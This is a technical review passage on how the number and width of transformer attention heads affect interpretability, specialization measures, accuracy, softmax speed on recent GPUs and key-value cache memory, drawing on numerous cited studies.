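Narrower heads look better in every column. Kerce and Fox conclude that interpretability and capacity can improve together, and they recommend at least 8 heads for models meant to be interpreted. They also advise against heads with fewer than 32 dimensions, but they tested none that narrow, so their results don't extend to the 16-dimensional heads in OpenAI's sparse models.

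The fall in loss may not occur in other models. In a model of width 768, *SAS* (2025) found that predictions were best with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and gradually worsened as the heads became narrower.

### Figures that don't fit together

The fractions in the table suggest a problem, because a width of 512 can't be divided evenly among 6 or 12 heads. The basic model's width of 516 can, but it can't be divided evenly among 8 or 16. So some of the five models must have had a different width from the others, or heads of unequal size.

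The losses are also inconsistent. A six-head model with Kronecker attention and a 4,000-token vocabulary, trained for three passes through the data, has a loss of 2.48 in the first table and 2.84 in the second. That gap is six times the improvement from 4 heads to 16. Some undescribed difference between the two experiments evidently affects the loss much more than head count does.

Kerce and Fox report one loss for each design and no spread across repeated runs, so a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring rows means little. The overall trend is less likely to be noise, because chance alone would put five losses in perfect order only once in 120 times. But the unexplained differences in width could still account for part of the trend.

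### What a specialization score measures

The specialization score doubled, which is too large a change to blame on small differences in width. It is defined as

$$\frac{1}{h(h-1)}\sum_{a \ne b}\left(1 - \frac{p_a \cdot p_b}{\lVert p_a\rVert\,\lVert p_b\rVert}\right)$$

where $p_a$ is the attention pattern of head $a$, averaged over many texts. The score is 0 if all heads have the same average pattern and 1 if no two of them overlap.

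This score measures how much heads differ from one another, but whether a head is monosemantic or polysemantic doesn't depend on what other heads do. Suppose one head handles years and brackets, and another handles surnames and line breaks. If they never attend to the same place, the score is 1, even though each head has two unrelated jobs. Two heads that both attend to the previous token would score 0, even if one only copies its spelling and the other only copies its part of speech.

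The score can also rise just because attention becomes more concentrated. If two heads each spread their attention evenly over $k$ tokens picked at random from $n$, the expected score is $1 - k/n$. A drop in entropy from 3.2 to 2.1 nats is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 8 tokens instead of 25. In a text of 50 tokens, that would raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.84. The text length is invented and real heads don't attend at random, but much of the apparent specialization could simply reflect the drop in entropy.

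Averaging over texts causes a different problem because it can hide differences between heads. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads of 8 dimensions in each layer, to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. On average, all eight heads in the second layer attended to the correct label in much the same way, so they would get a low specialization score. On individual sequences, however, their attention could be quite different.

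The same heads also seemed to depend on one another. When Singh and colleagues sharpened one head's attention, it did better at the task if they had removed the other heads, but the model often did worse if the others were still active. They suspect that the heads store the thousands of character–label pairs in superposition, though they call the evidence preliminary. If they are right, even heads as narrow as 8 dimensions can share work when there is far more to store than the layer has dimensions.

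A score based on attention patterns also doesn't measure what heads copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to find the training examples that help induction heads develop. A measure of both where the heads attend and what they write worked better for this than a measure of where they attend alone.

Kerce and Fox offer more direct evidence from a test of coreference, which is working out whom or what a word such as "she" refers to. In a model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48.3 percent of cases. In the dense model, several heads each did so in 25 to 30 percent of cases. This suggests that restricting communication concentrates a function in one head. But Kerce and Fox compared mixing rules, not head sizes, and the head could have had other functions that the test didn't cover.

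Kerce and Fox also multiplied all attention scores by 16 in trained models, which forces each head to attend almost entirely to one token. Loss rose by 16 percent with Kronecker mixing, 20 percent with dense mixing and 27 percent with independent mixing. They take the modest increases as a sign that the models pick out particular tokens instead of relying on subtle blends. However, loss rose most with independent mixing, which restricts heads the most, so the test gives no reason to think that isolating heads makes their attention more clear-cut.

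### Measuring how much one head does

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) distinguish two changes that a specialization score conflates. Heads differentiate when they become different from one another, and a head specializes when it becomes suited to a particular kind of data.

A head's complexity is roughly how precisely one has to specify its weights to keep the model's loss low. In a two-layer model, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had low complexity. Other heads had memorised many common token sequences, and in the second layer, those that had memorised more had higher complexity. These memorising heads were clearly different from the induction heads, so a score like Kerce and Fox's could count them as specialised even though they stored the most separate patterns.

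Two induction heads had nearly the same complexity on ordinary text, but one had much higher complexity when measured on computer code alone. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and found that the one with higher complexity on code mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

Complexity comes closer than a specialization score to counting a head's jobs, though one complicated job could also make it high. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they are more confident in the ranking of heads. They did not compare different head sizes.

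Another option is to remove a head and see how many abilities suffer. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) does this for models that generate images. It counts a head as polysemantic if removing it noticeably changes how the model distinguishes more than one feature, such as color and shape. A similar test could compare language models with different head sizes. A head with one general job that many abilities depend on would also look polysemantic, so the test would have to account for such heads.

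### Two heads for every task

Counting jobs is much easier in a model whose tasks the researchers chose. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention layer on prompts with 40 examples. Each example paired a list of input numbers $x_\ell$ with an answer $y_\ell$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The weights changed from prompt to prompt, so the layer had to use the examples to predict the answer for a new input $x_q$.

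With one task and two heads, training produced a pair of opposites:

$$\hat y = \mu\sum_\ell \left(p^+_\ell - p^-_\ell\right) y_\ell, \qquad p^{\pm}_\ell \propto e^{\pm\omega\,x_\ell \cdot x_q}$$

The positive head attends more to examples whose inputs resemble the new one, and adds their answers. The negative head attends more to examples whose inputs point the opposite way, and subtracts theirs. In the trained model, $\omega$ was only about 0.13, and for such small values the prediction is approximately

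$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

where $L$ is the number of examples and $\bar x$ is their average input. This is one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting weights to data. Two heads did this better than one could. Models with three or four heads learned the same calculation, sometimes leaving a head with weights close to zero.

The researchers then gave the layer two tasks at once, with six inputs. Task 1 depended on inputs 1 to 4, and task 2 on inputs 3 to 6. The division of work depended on the number of heads:

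- One head served both tasks with a single attention pattern, which gave slightly more weight to the two shared inputs.
- Two heads formed one positive–negative pair, which also served both tasks.
- Three heads all worked on both tasks, in a more complicated arrangement.
- Four heads formed two pairs, one for each task. Each pair ignored the inputs that its task didn't need and contributed nothing to the other task.

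The three-head model made almost the same predictions as the four-head model. An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Each head has attention weights, which determine how strongly each input affects where the head attends, and an output weight for each task.

| | Attention weight, inputs 1–2 | Inputs 3–4 | Inputs 5–6 | Output weight, task 1 | Output weight, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
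| Head 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

When the attention weights are small compared with the scale of the scores, an input's effect on a task is proportional to attention weight times output weight, summed over the heads. For task 1, this sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for inputs 1 and 2, 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 for inputs 5 and 6, so the task uses exactly the four inputs it should. For task 2, the sums are 0, 6 and 6, which is also correct.

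The signs in this example match those in the trained model. Head 1 is negative for both tasks, head 2 is positive for both, and head 3 is negative for task 1 but positive for task 2. It would be hard to tell what head 3 does by studying it alone. In the example, removing head 3 would make task 1 respond to inputs 5 and 6, which are irrelevant to that task, and would halve task 1's response to inputs 1 and 2.

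He, Pan and colleagues expect the pattern to extend to $N$ tasks. With at least $2N$ heads, each task would get its own group of two or more, while with between 2 and $2N$ heads, tasks would have to share heads. They tested only two tasks, and the three-head arrangement varied between runs.

The experiment supports the idea that with enough heads, tasks can stop sharing them, but it tested this under favorable conditions. Adding heads left each one at full size, whereas adding heads to a layer of fixed width makes each one smaller. Even then, each task had its own pair of heads rather than a single head. A language model would also need at least twice as many heads as tasks in each layer, which seems infeasible if a layer performs hundreds of tasks.

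In other small experiments, heads have divided the work more neatly. He, Pan and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which each head learned one task, but the tasks shared no inputs and training began from specially chosen weights. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a model with one head learned in distinct phases, but these largely disappeared in a model with two heads, where each head took on a different strategy.

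### Heads that differ but still mix features

Heads can all become different without any of them becoming easy to interpret. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a task in which one token in a sequence carries a signal, the others are pure noise, and the layer must copy the token with the signal. The signal combines several hidden features in proportions that vary between sequences. Each head scores tokens by their dot product with a single learned vector, and the layer averages the outputs of all heads.

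Early in training, all heads move together towards the signal's average if it is nonzero. Later they separate and learn the remaining features one after another, starting with the strongest. With an ordinary softmax, however, they don't end up with one feature each. With three features and eight heads, each head responds to all three features, with a different one of the eight possible combinations of plus and minus signs. One head has a positive sign for all three, and another has a positive sign for the first two and a negative sign for the third.

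Each head in this result scores tokens with one vector, so it has only one effective query-key dimension, the fewest possible, but that direction can still lie between several features. Narrowing a head reduces the number of directions it can use but doesn't make them line up with single features.

Extra heads can also do harm. With an ordinary softmax, a head that finds no signal must still copy something, so it copies noise. A learned output weight can weaken a head overall, but can't switch it off for one sequence and on for the next. Sagitova and colleagues prove that no setting of these weights removes the error completely if signals can point in opposite directions.

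They consider two ways of letting heads switch off. One adds an extra term to the softmax so that a head can put its attention on nothing. The other, which they call Bayes-softmax, makes all heads compete for the same attention:

$$A^a_j = \frac{e^{s^a_j + b_a}}{\frac1h\sum_{c=1}^{h}\sum_m e^{s^c_m + b_c}}$$

Here $s^a_j$ is the score that head $a$ gives token $j$, and $b_a$ is a learned constant for that head. A head with low scores everywhere gets almost no weight. Under this rule, heads tended to learn single features. In a test on handwritten digit images, ten ordinary heads each mixed several digits, while ten Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digit patterns.

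Changing the softmax therefore made heads easier to recognise without changing their number or size. Gao and colleagues similarly reported that attention sinks, which also let a head attend to nothing in particular, led to cleaner circuits. A designer who adds more heads may need to give them a way to attend to nothing.

Surplus heads aren't always harmful, though. In the regression experiments, their weights could end up close to zero. Sagitova and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Their model also leaves out the output matrices and MLP layers, which might filter out some of the noise in a real transformer.

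### Models with shared keys and values

Comparing existing language models avoids the artificial tasks but introduces other problems. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, in which each head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which six or seven heads share one set. The tasks were naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, until performance had fallen by 80 percent.

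| Model | Recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The column for facts uses only facts known to every model in the same family.) Venkatesh concludes that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits in a few heads and makes large models easier to interpret. But the two families differ in much more than this:

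- They have different training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these from the effect of shared keys and values would require models trained to match in everything else.
- They have different numbers of layers and heads. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12.
- Pythia had to complete statements of fact, while Qwen2.5 had to answer questions. The test used 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.
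- The models differ in ability. Pythia-160M can't continue the repeated sequences at all, so its entry in that column doesn't describe a working circuit.

Head dimension is one of the few things that match across the model families. It is 64 in the smallest model of each family and 128 in the other two models, so comparing the families can't show whether narrower heads are easier to read.

It is also unclear what one removal means. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once. Venkatesh reports that removing one shared set in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B gives the same remaining accuracy on facts, 1.7 percent, as removing all the heads in that layer. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of removals needed is one in the results table but eight in the text.

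Another, less encouraging explanation for the low counts is that removing the heads may damage the model in general rather than break a particular circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both names and facts were in the first layer, and removing a large part of that layer affects every later one. Venkatesh found that removing random heads from middle layers did no harm, but that doesn't rule out general damage from the first layer. A better check would be whether the same removal also ruins the model's predictions on unrelated text.

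The counts measure how many heads each task needs, so even if they are right, a head may still perform several tasks. For example, if the same few heads are essential for both tracking names and recalling capitals, they are easy to find but polysemantic.

Differences of a few heads can also arise by chance. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined ten versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. All of them named the recipient correctly at least 91 percent of the time. The smallest set of heads found to be enough to carry the answer had one head in two versions, two in four, three in three and five in one. Although this study measured which heads are sufficient and Venkatesh measured which are necessary, the variation is a reason not to read much into a gap between one head and two to five. The gaps for repeated sequences and facts are much larger.

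*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads in layer 12 of a model that compresses each layer's keys and values into one short vector. Earlier work had found such heads in several layers. The paper hypothesizes that induction heads work more efficiently when they share a compressed vector. If so, a design meant to save memory could also affect where researchers find a behaviour.

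The Pythia family contains a closer comparison of head sizes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) lists Pythia-1B as having 16 layers with 8 heads of 256 dimensions each, and Pythia-1.4B as having 24 layers with 16 heads of 128. Both have a residual width of 2,048 and were trained on the same data, so they differ mainly in depth and in how the width is divided among heads. A survey like the one Kissane and colleagues made of GPT-2 small could count the functions of heads in both models. It would still provide little evidence about 16-dimensional heads, which are one-eighth as wide as those in Pythia-1.4B.

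## What narrower heads cost in accuracy, speed and memory

In ordinary training, narrowing attention heads to 32 dimensions seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, and narrowing them to 16 seems to reduce it only a little, though the evidence comes from small models and short texts. The loss of speed could be much larger on current chips. The memory a model needs for keys and values doesn't have to change.

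### Accuracy at a fixed width

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, compared head sizes in an English-to-German translation model with a residual width of 512. A better model has lower perplexity and a higher BLEU score, which measures how closely its translations match human ones.

| Heads × dimension | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 × 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
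| 8 × 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 × 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 × 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

Heads of 16 dimensions did slightly worse than the best setting and about as well as heads of 128. Another test kept 8 heads with 64-dimensional values but cut the queries and keys to 16 dimensions, and perplexity rose to 5.16. The model with 32 heads did better than that even though its values were narrow too, so the extra heads made up for much of the lost width. (The comparison isn't exact, because the cut also removed about a tenth of the model's parameters.)

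*Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) measured accuracy and speed in models with a residual width of 768, the same as GPT-2 small's. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text before fine-tuning on tasks that included SQuAD.

| Heads × dimension | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps | SQuAD F1 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 128 | 2.010 | 1.695 | 89.88 | 0.14 |
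| 12 × 64 | 1.982 | 1.678 | 90.87 | 0.15 |
| 24 × 32 | 1.989 | 1.669 | 91.04 | 0.17 |
| 48 × 16 | 2.011 | 1.682 | 90.35 | 0.21 |

After an eighth of the training, 16-dimensional heads were clearly behind 64-dimensional heads. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 0.004, which is within the chance variation between repeated short runs, and 32-dimensional heads were ahead of both. Each full-length figure comes from a single run. According to the paper, performance drops from 24 heads to 48 because 16-dimensional keys are too short to give a good matching signal.

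*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) varied the number of heads along with other aspects of a model's shape. At a fixed number of parameters, loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. But in the paper's formula, loss is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so offsetting a 1 percent increase in loss takes about 14 percent more parameters, and offsetting a 3 percent increase takes nearly 50 percent more.

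Reducing head size from 64 dimensions to 16 raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 1.1 percent in the translation models and 0.2 percent in the text-filling models. Offsetting these increases would take about 16 percent and 3 percent more parameters, respectively. The formula used for these parameter estimates comes from a different kind of model, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

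Later experiments differ on the head size below which performance declines. In *SAS*, a 125-million-parameter model got worse below 64 dimensions. Its perplexity was 5.82 at 64 dimensions and 6.08 with a single head. BERT-large's scores dropped when heads had fewer than 128 dimensions, while the losses Kerce and Fox report kept falling as heads narrowed to 32.

*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) tested six-layer models whose residual width equalled head count times head dimension, so halving either one halved the width. Halving the dimension did less damage than halving the head count, so many narrow heads did better than a few wide ones of the same total width. But the models were trained on only a million tokens of text, far too few to produce a useful language model.

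The best size probably depends on the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) split a width of 128 into 1 to 128 heads. On a task that mainly required attending to the right places, even 128 one-dimensional heads succeeded. On a task that also required storing the rules of a cellular automaton, one-dimensional heads learned much more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss. Both tasks favoured many small heads, down to a minimum size that differed between the tasks.

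Narrow heads also do well when the matching is exact. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), a head turns its queries and keys into strings of plus and minus signs and copies from the latest token whose key equals the query. Heads of 16 dimensions gave the best predictions in models of up to 162 million parameters, although their advantage shrank as the models grew. A string of 16 signs can distinguish 65,536 keys, so short keys limit these heads much less than they limit softmax heads, where near matches also receive attention.

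A designer can also add heads without narrowing them. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) finds that loss then falls towards a floor as the number of heads $h$ grows, following a curve of the form $a\,h^b + c$, so at some point another head reduces loss too little to justify the extra weights and computation.

*Talking-Heads Attention* describes a method that can avoid the accuracy loss from narrow heads but makes the model harder to interpret. Heads mix their scores before the softmax and their attention weights after it. With this mixing, the model with 48 heads of 16 dimensions reached a loss of 1.603, better than any ordinary split of the same width, and in BERT even 768 heads of one dimension worked well. But after training, the heads mixed so thoroughly that they did not rely mainly on their own scores. Because a query and key are no longer tied to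 a particular value, researchers can't study one head's attention and copying as a unit.

### Longer texts and larger models

The largest recent comparison, by Tokui and colleagues, tested only wide heads. Pretraining loss was almost the same with heads of 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The losses were 1.908, 1.908 and 1.913 in their models with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.705, 1.704 and 1.700 in those with 3 billion. These differences may understate the effect of head size, because it changed in only one layer in four. The other layers, which attend to the latest 512 tokens, always had heads of 256 dimensions.

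Models with wide heads were still better at retrieval from long texts after fine-tuning on instructions. The larger models then scored 48 with 128-dimensional heads and 58 with 512-dimensional ones. Tokui and colleagues also counted retrieval heads, which find the requested item in a long text. The smaller models had about 7 retrieval heads among 96 heads of 128 dimensions, and about 6 among 24 heads of 512. Splitting the width into more heads added hardly any retrieval heads, so a smaller share of the attention weights was used for retrieval.

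None of the language-model tests with 16-dimensional heads used texts nearly this long. The text-filling models and the models in *SAS* processed 512 tokens at a time. If the disadvantage of narrow heads in long texts continues below 128 dimensions, a frontier model with 16-dimensional heads could have a good pretraining loss and still be poor at finding information in a long document. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

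### How many heads the data need

If a model's width is fixed, narrower heads mean more heads, and the model may not need them all. In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the number in advance from the intrinsic dimension of the token vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. They hypothesized that if token vectors vary in about ten directions, a layer can't make much use of more than about ten heads.

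To estimate the dimension, Boya and colleagues took 60,000 token vectors from DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a network to compress each one into a short code and reconstruct it. During training they repeatedly cut the code off at random points, which forced the network to put the most important information first. They counted how many entries of the code varied substantially.

The count depends heavily on how strongly training penalises using more entries, ranging from 34 under the weakest penalty to about 5 under the strongest. Boya and colleagues chose the penalty at the bend in the curve of reconstruction errors, which gave an estimate of 9.2.

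They then trained small classifiers with either 10 or 32 heads of 16 dimensions, using ten random seeds for each:

| Task | 10 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is positive or negative | 82.13% | 81.95% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 70.47% | 70.37% |

The 10-head models were as accurate as the 32-head models, with 69 percent fewer attention weights. They were also slightly more accurate than models trained with 32 heads and pruned to 10, which reached 81.50 percent on the first task after further training.

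This is weak evidence for the method. The classifiers had only four layers and a residual width of 128. On the second task, always giving the more common answer scores 68.4 percent, so neither model had learned much. Boya and colleagues tested no other head counts, so 6 heads might have done just as well. They also chose 10 heads using an early version of the analysis that contained an error, and they corrected the estimate only after they had chosen that number.

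Still, if 10 narrow heads can perform as well as 32, a designer could narrow the heads without adding more, and researchers would have fewer to examine. But each head might then have to do more jobs, and the study didn't look at what any of them did.

### Why the softmax becomes slow

Narrower heads are slower mostly because they compute more softmax exponentials relative to their matrix operations. For each pair of tokens, a head performs $d_{head}$ multiplications and about as many additions to compute the score, and the same again to add the value to its average, or about $4\,d_{head}$ matrix operations for each exponential. This count leaves out the softmax's other steps, such as subtracting the largest score and adding up the exponentials. A head of 128 dimensions performs 512 matrix operations per exponential, while a head of 16 performs only 64.

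Chips are much faster at matrix operations than at exponentials. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion matrix operations per second at 16-bit precision but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, according to *FlashAttention-3* (2024), which presents a fast program for computing attention. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the imbalance grew in the next generation. According to the accompanying post, matrix speed rose from 1 quadrillion operations per second on the H100 to 2.25 quadrillion on the B200, while the number of units that compute exponentials stayed the same. The newer B300 computes twice as many exponentials per clock cycle as the B200 (*FLAMIA*, 2026).

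These figures allow an estimate for a layer whose heads have a total width of 2,048:

| | 16 heads of 128 | 32 heads of 64 | 128 heads of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per pair of tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per pair of tokens | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Exponential time ÷ matrix time, H100 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Exponential time ÷ matrix time, B200 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Exponential time ÷ matrix time, B300 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

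(The last two rows assume the H100's clock speed, and the last also assumes the B200's matrix speed.)

A good program does both kinds of work at once, so the slower kind determines the running time. Attention with 16-dimensional heads would take about four times as long as with 128-dimensional heads on an H100, and about eight times as long on a B200. The B200 would run the 16-dimensional version only about 12 percent faster than the H100, because its faster matrix units would be idle most of the time.

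The limited speed measurements available are consistent with this. Overlapping the two kinds of work raised *FlashAttention-3*'s speed with 128-dimensional heads from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4 peaks at 1,605 trillion on the B200, or 71 percent of the chip's limit. With 16-dimensional heads, the exponential units would cap the speed at about an eighth of the limit. This figure is calculated rather than measured, because *FlashAttention-3*'s benchmarks don't go below 64 dimensions.

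Narrower heads would slow the whole model less than they slow the computation of attention scores. According to the operation counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, comparing and averaging tokens takes about $n/(12\,d_{model})$ times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. For a residual width of 2,048 and a text of 2,048 tokens, this ratio is one-twelfth. Going from 128-dimensional heads to 16-dimensional ones would then make the model about 23 percent slower on an H100 and 54 percent slower on a B200. At 24,576 tokens, the model would take 2.5 times as long on an H100 and 4.5 times as long on a B200. Wider models would slow down less at the same text length. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a text of 8,192 tokens, the slowdown on an H100 would be about 16 percent.

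On the older hardware used for the text-filling models, each training step took 0.21 seconds with 48 heads of 16 dimensions and 0.14 seconds with 6 heads of 128, even though the number of multiplications was the same. A model with 24 heads of 64 dimensions took 0.22 seconds per step, almost the same as the 48-head model, but had twice the attention weights and a loss of 1.625 instead of 1.682. A developer who chooses narrow heads therefore also gives up the accuracy that a larger model with wider heads could have reached in about the same training time.

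### What better software and chips could fix

As long as every head has its own softmax, 128 heads need eight times as many exponentials as 16 heads, but the time each exponential takes depends on the software and the chip. *MpFA* (2026) divides the exponentials between the dedicated hardware units and a polynomial approximation, and *FLAMIA* computes some of them by manipulating the bits of a number directly. Chip designers can also add capacity for exponentials, as they did in the B300.

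Other trends favour wide heads. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) points out that 4-bit arithmetic speeds up the matrix products on Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the softmax between them. Some number formats also suit wide heads better. In one 4-bit format that *MpFA* describes, each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor, so a query with 16 entries would fill only half a block.

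Narrow heads would probably also need their own software. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) cites a separate engineering effort to speed up training with 64-dimensional heads.

A simple attention program stores every attention pattern in full. For 8,192 tokens at 16 bits per number, each pattern takes 134 megabytes, so a layer needs 2.1 gigabytes for 16 heads and 17 gigabytes for 128. FlashAttention avoids this memory use by working through the patterns in small tiles and never storing them whole. But interpretability researchers who want to look at the patterns still have to save them, and with 128 heads instead of 16 they would have eight times as many to save and examine.

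Narrower heads should reduce traffic to and from the chip's main memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives FlashAttention's traffic for one head as proportional to $n^2 d_{head}^2$. At a fixed total width, the traffic for all heads together is then proportional to $d_{head}$, so heads of 16 dimensions would need an eighth as much as heads of 128. This doesn't help much when computing the exponentials is the bottleneck.

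### Keys and values in memory

While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This key-value cache holds

$$2 \cdot g \cdot d_{head}$$

numbers per token in each layer, where $g$ is the number of separate sets of keys and values. If every head has its own set, $g$ equals the head count, and the cache depends only on total width. Many models let several heads share a set, and then the effect of narrower heads depends on what the designer keeps fixed:

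| Numbers cached per token and layer | 32 heads of 128 | 256 heads of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every head has its own set | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Four heads share each set | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Eight sets in total | 2,048 | 256 |
| One set for all heads | 256 | 32 |

Tokui and colleagues kept four heads per set, so all three of their larger models cached 2,048 numbers per token in each layer that attends to the whole text. With ten such layers and 16-bit numbers, the cache for a text of 262,144 tokens takes up about 11 gigabytes whatever the head size.

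Keeping eight sets of keys and values while narrowing the heads would cut the cache to an eighth of its size, but 32 heads would then share each set of 16-dimensional keys and values. The layer would lose much of its capacity, and its heads would be less separate than one would expect from their number.

Narrow heads should hardly slow down text generation. To produce each token, the model has to read the whole cache, and an H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second. With four heads sharing each set of keys and values, reading one earlier token's keys and values in one layer takes about 1.2 nanoseconds, while computing 256 exponentials takes less than 0.07 nanoseconds. The slowdown would mainly affect training and the processing of long prompts, where the chip handles many tokens at once.

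### Why models use 64 or 128 dimensions

Head dimension has changed little since 2017. The original transformer used 64, and recent open-weight models such as Llama 3.1-8B and Ministral 3 use 128. Tokui and colleagues observe that the larger models in the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families still have more heads rather than wider ones.

Head sizes are partly a matter of habit. Boya and colleagues write that if one asks why a model has 8, 12 or 16 heads, "the honest answer is usually that a previous model did". *Latest Exact Match Attention* uses 64 dimensions for speed, although 16 predicted better in its tests. Hardware also limits how wide heads can be. In *MpFA*'s layout, two blocks of scores and two blocks of outputs, each 128 columns wide, fill the B200's fast memory for intermediate results. An output block is as wide as the head, so a wider head would need a different layout. Tokui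 and colleagues stopped at 512 dimensions because going further would require more efficient attention programs.

Position encoding may also be a reason to avoid very narrow heads. In the layers that attend to the whole text, Tokui and colleagues reserve 64 dimensions of each head for position and leave the rest for content. A 16-dimensional head is too small for the position part alone, so a developer using heads that narrow would also have to change how the model encodes position.

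The slowdown from narrow heads may matter less to a developer who wants a readable model. Weight-sparse training already takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training, and a slowdown of even a few times would be small beside that. For a developer of an ordinary frontier model, a slowdown of 16 to 54 percent on short texts, and much more on long ones, would be a lot to accept for a benefit that nobody has measured.
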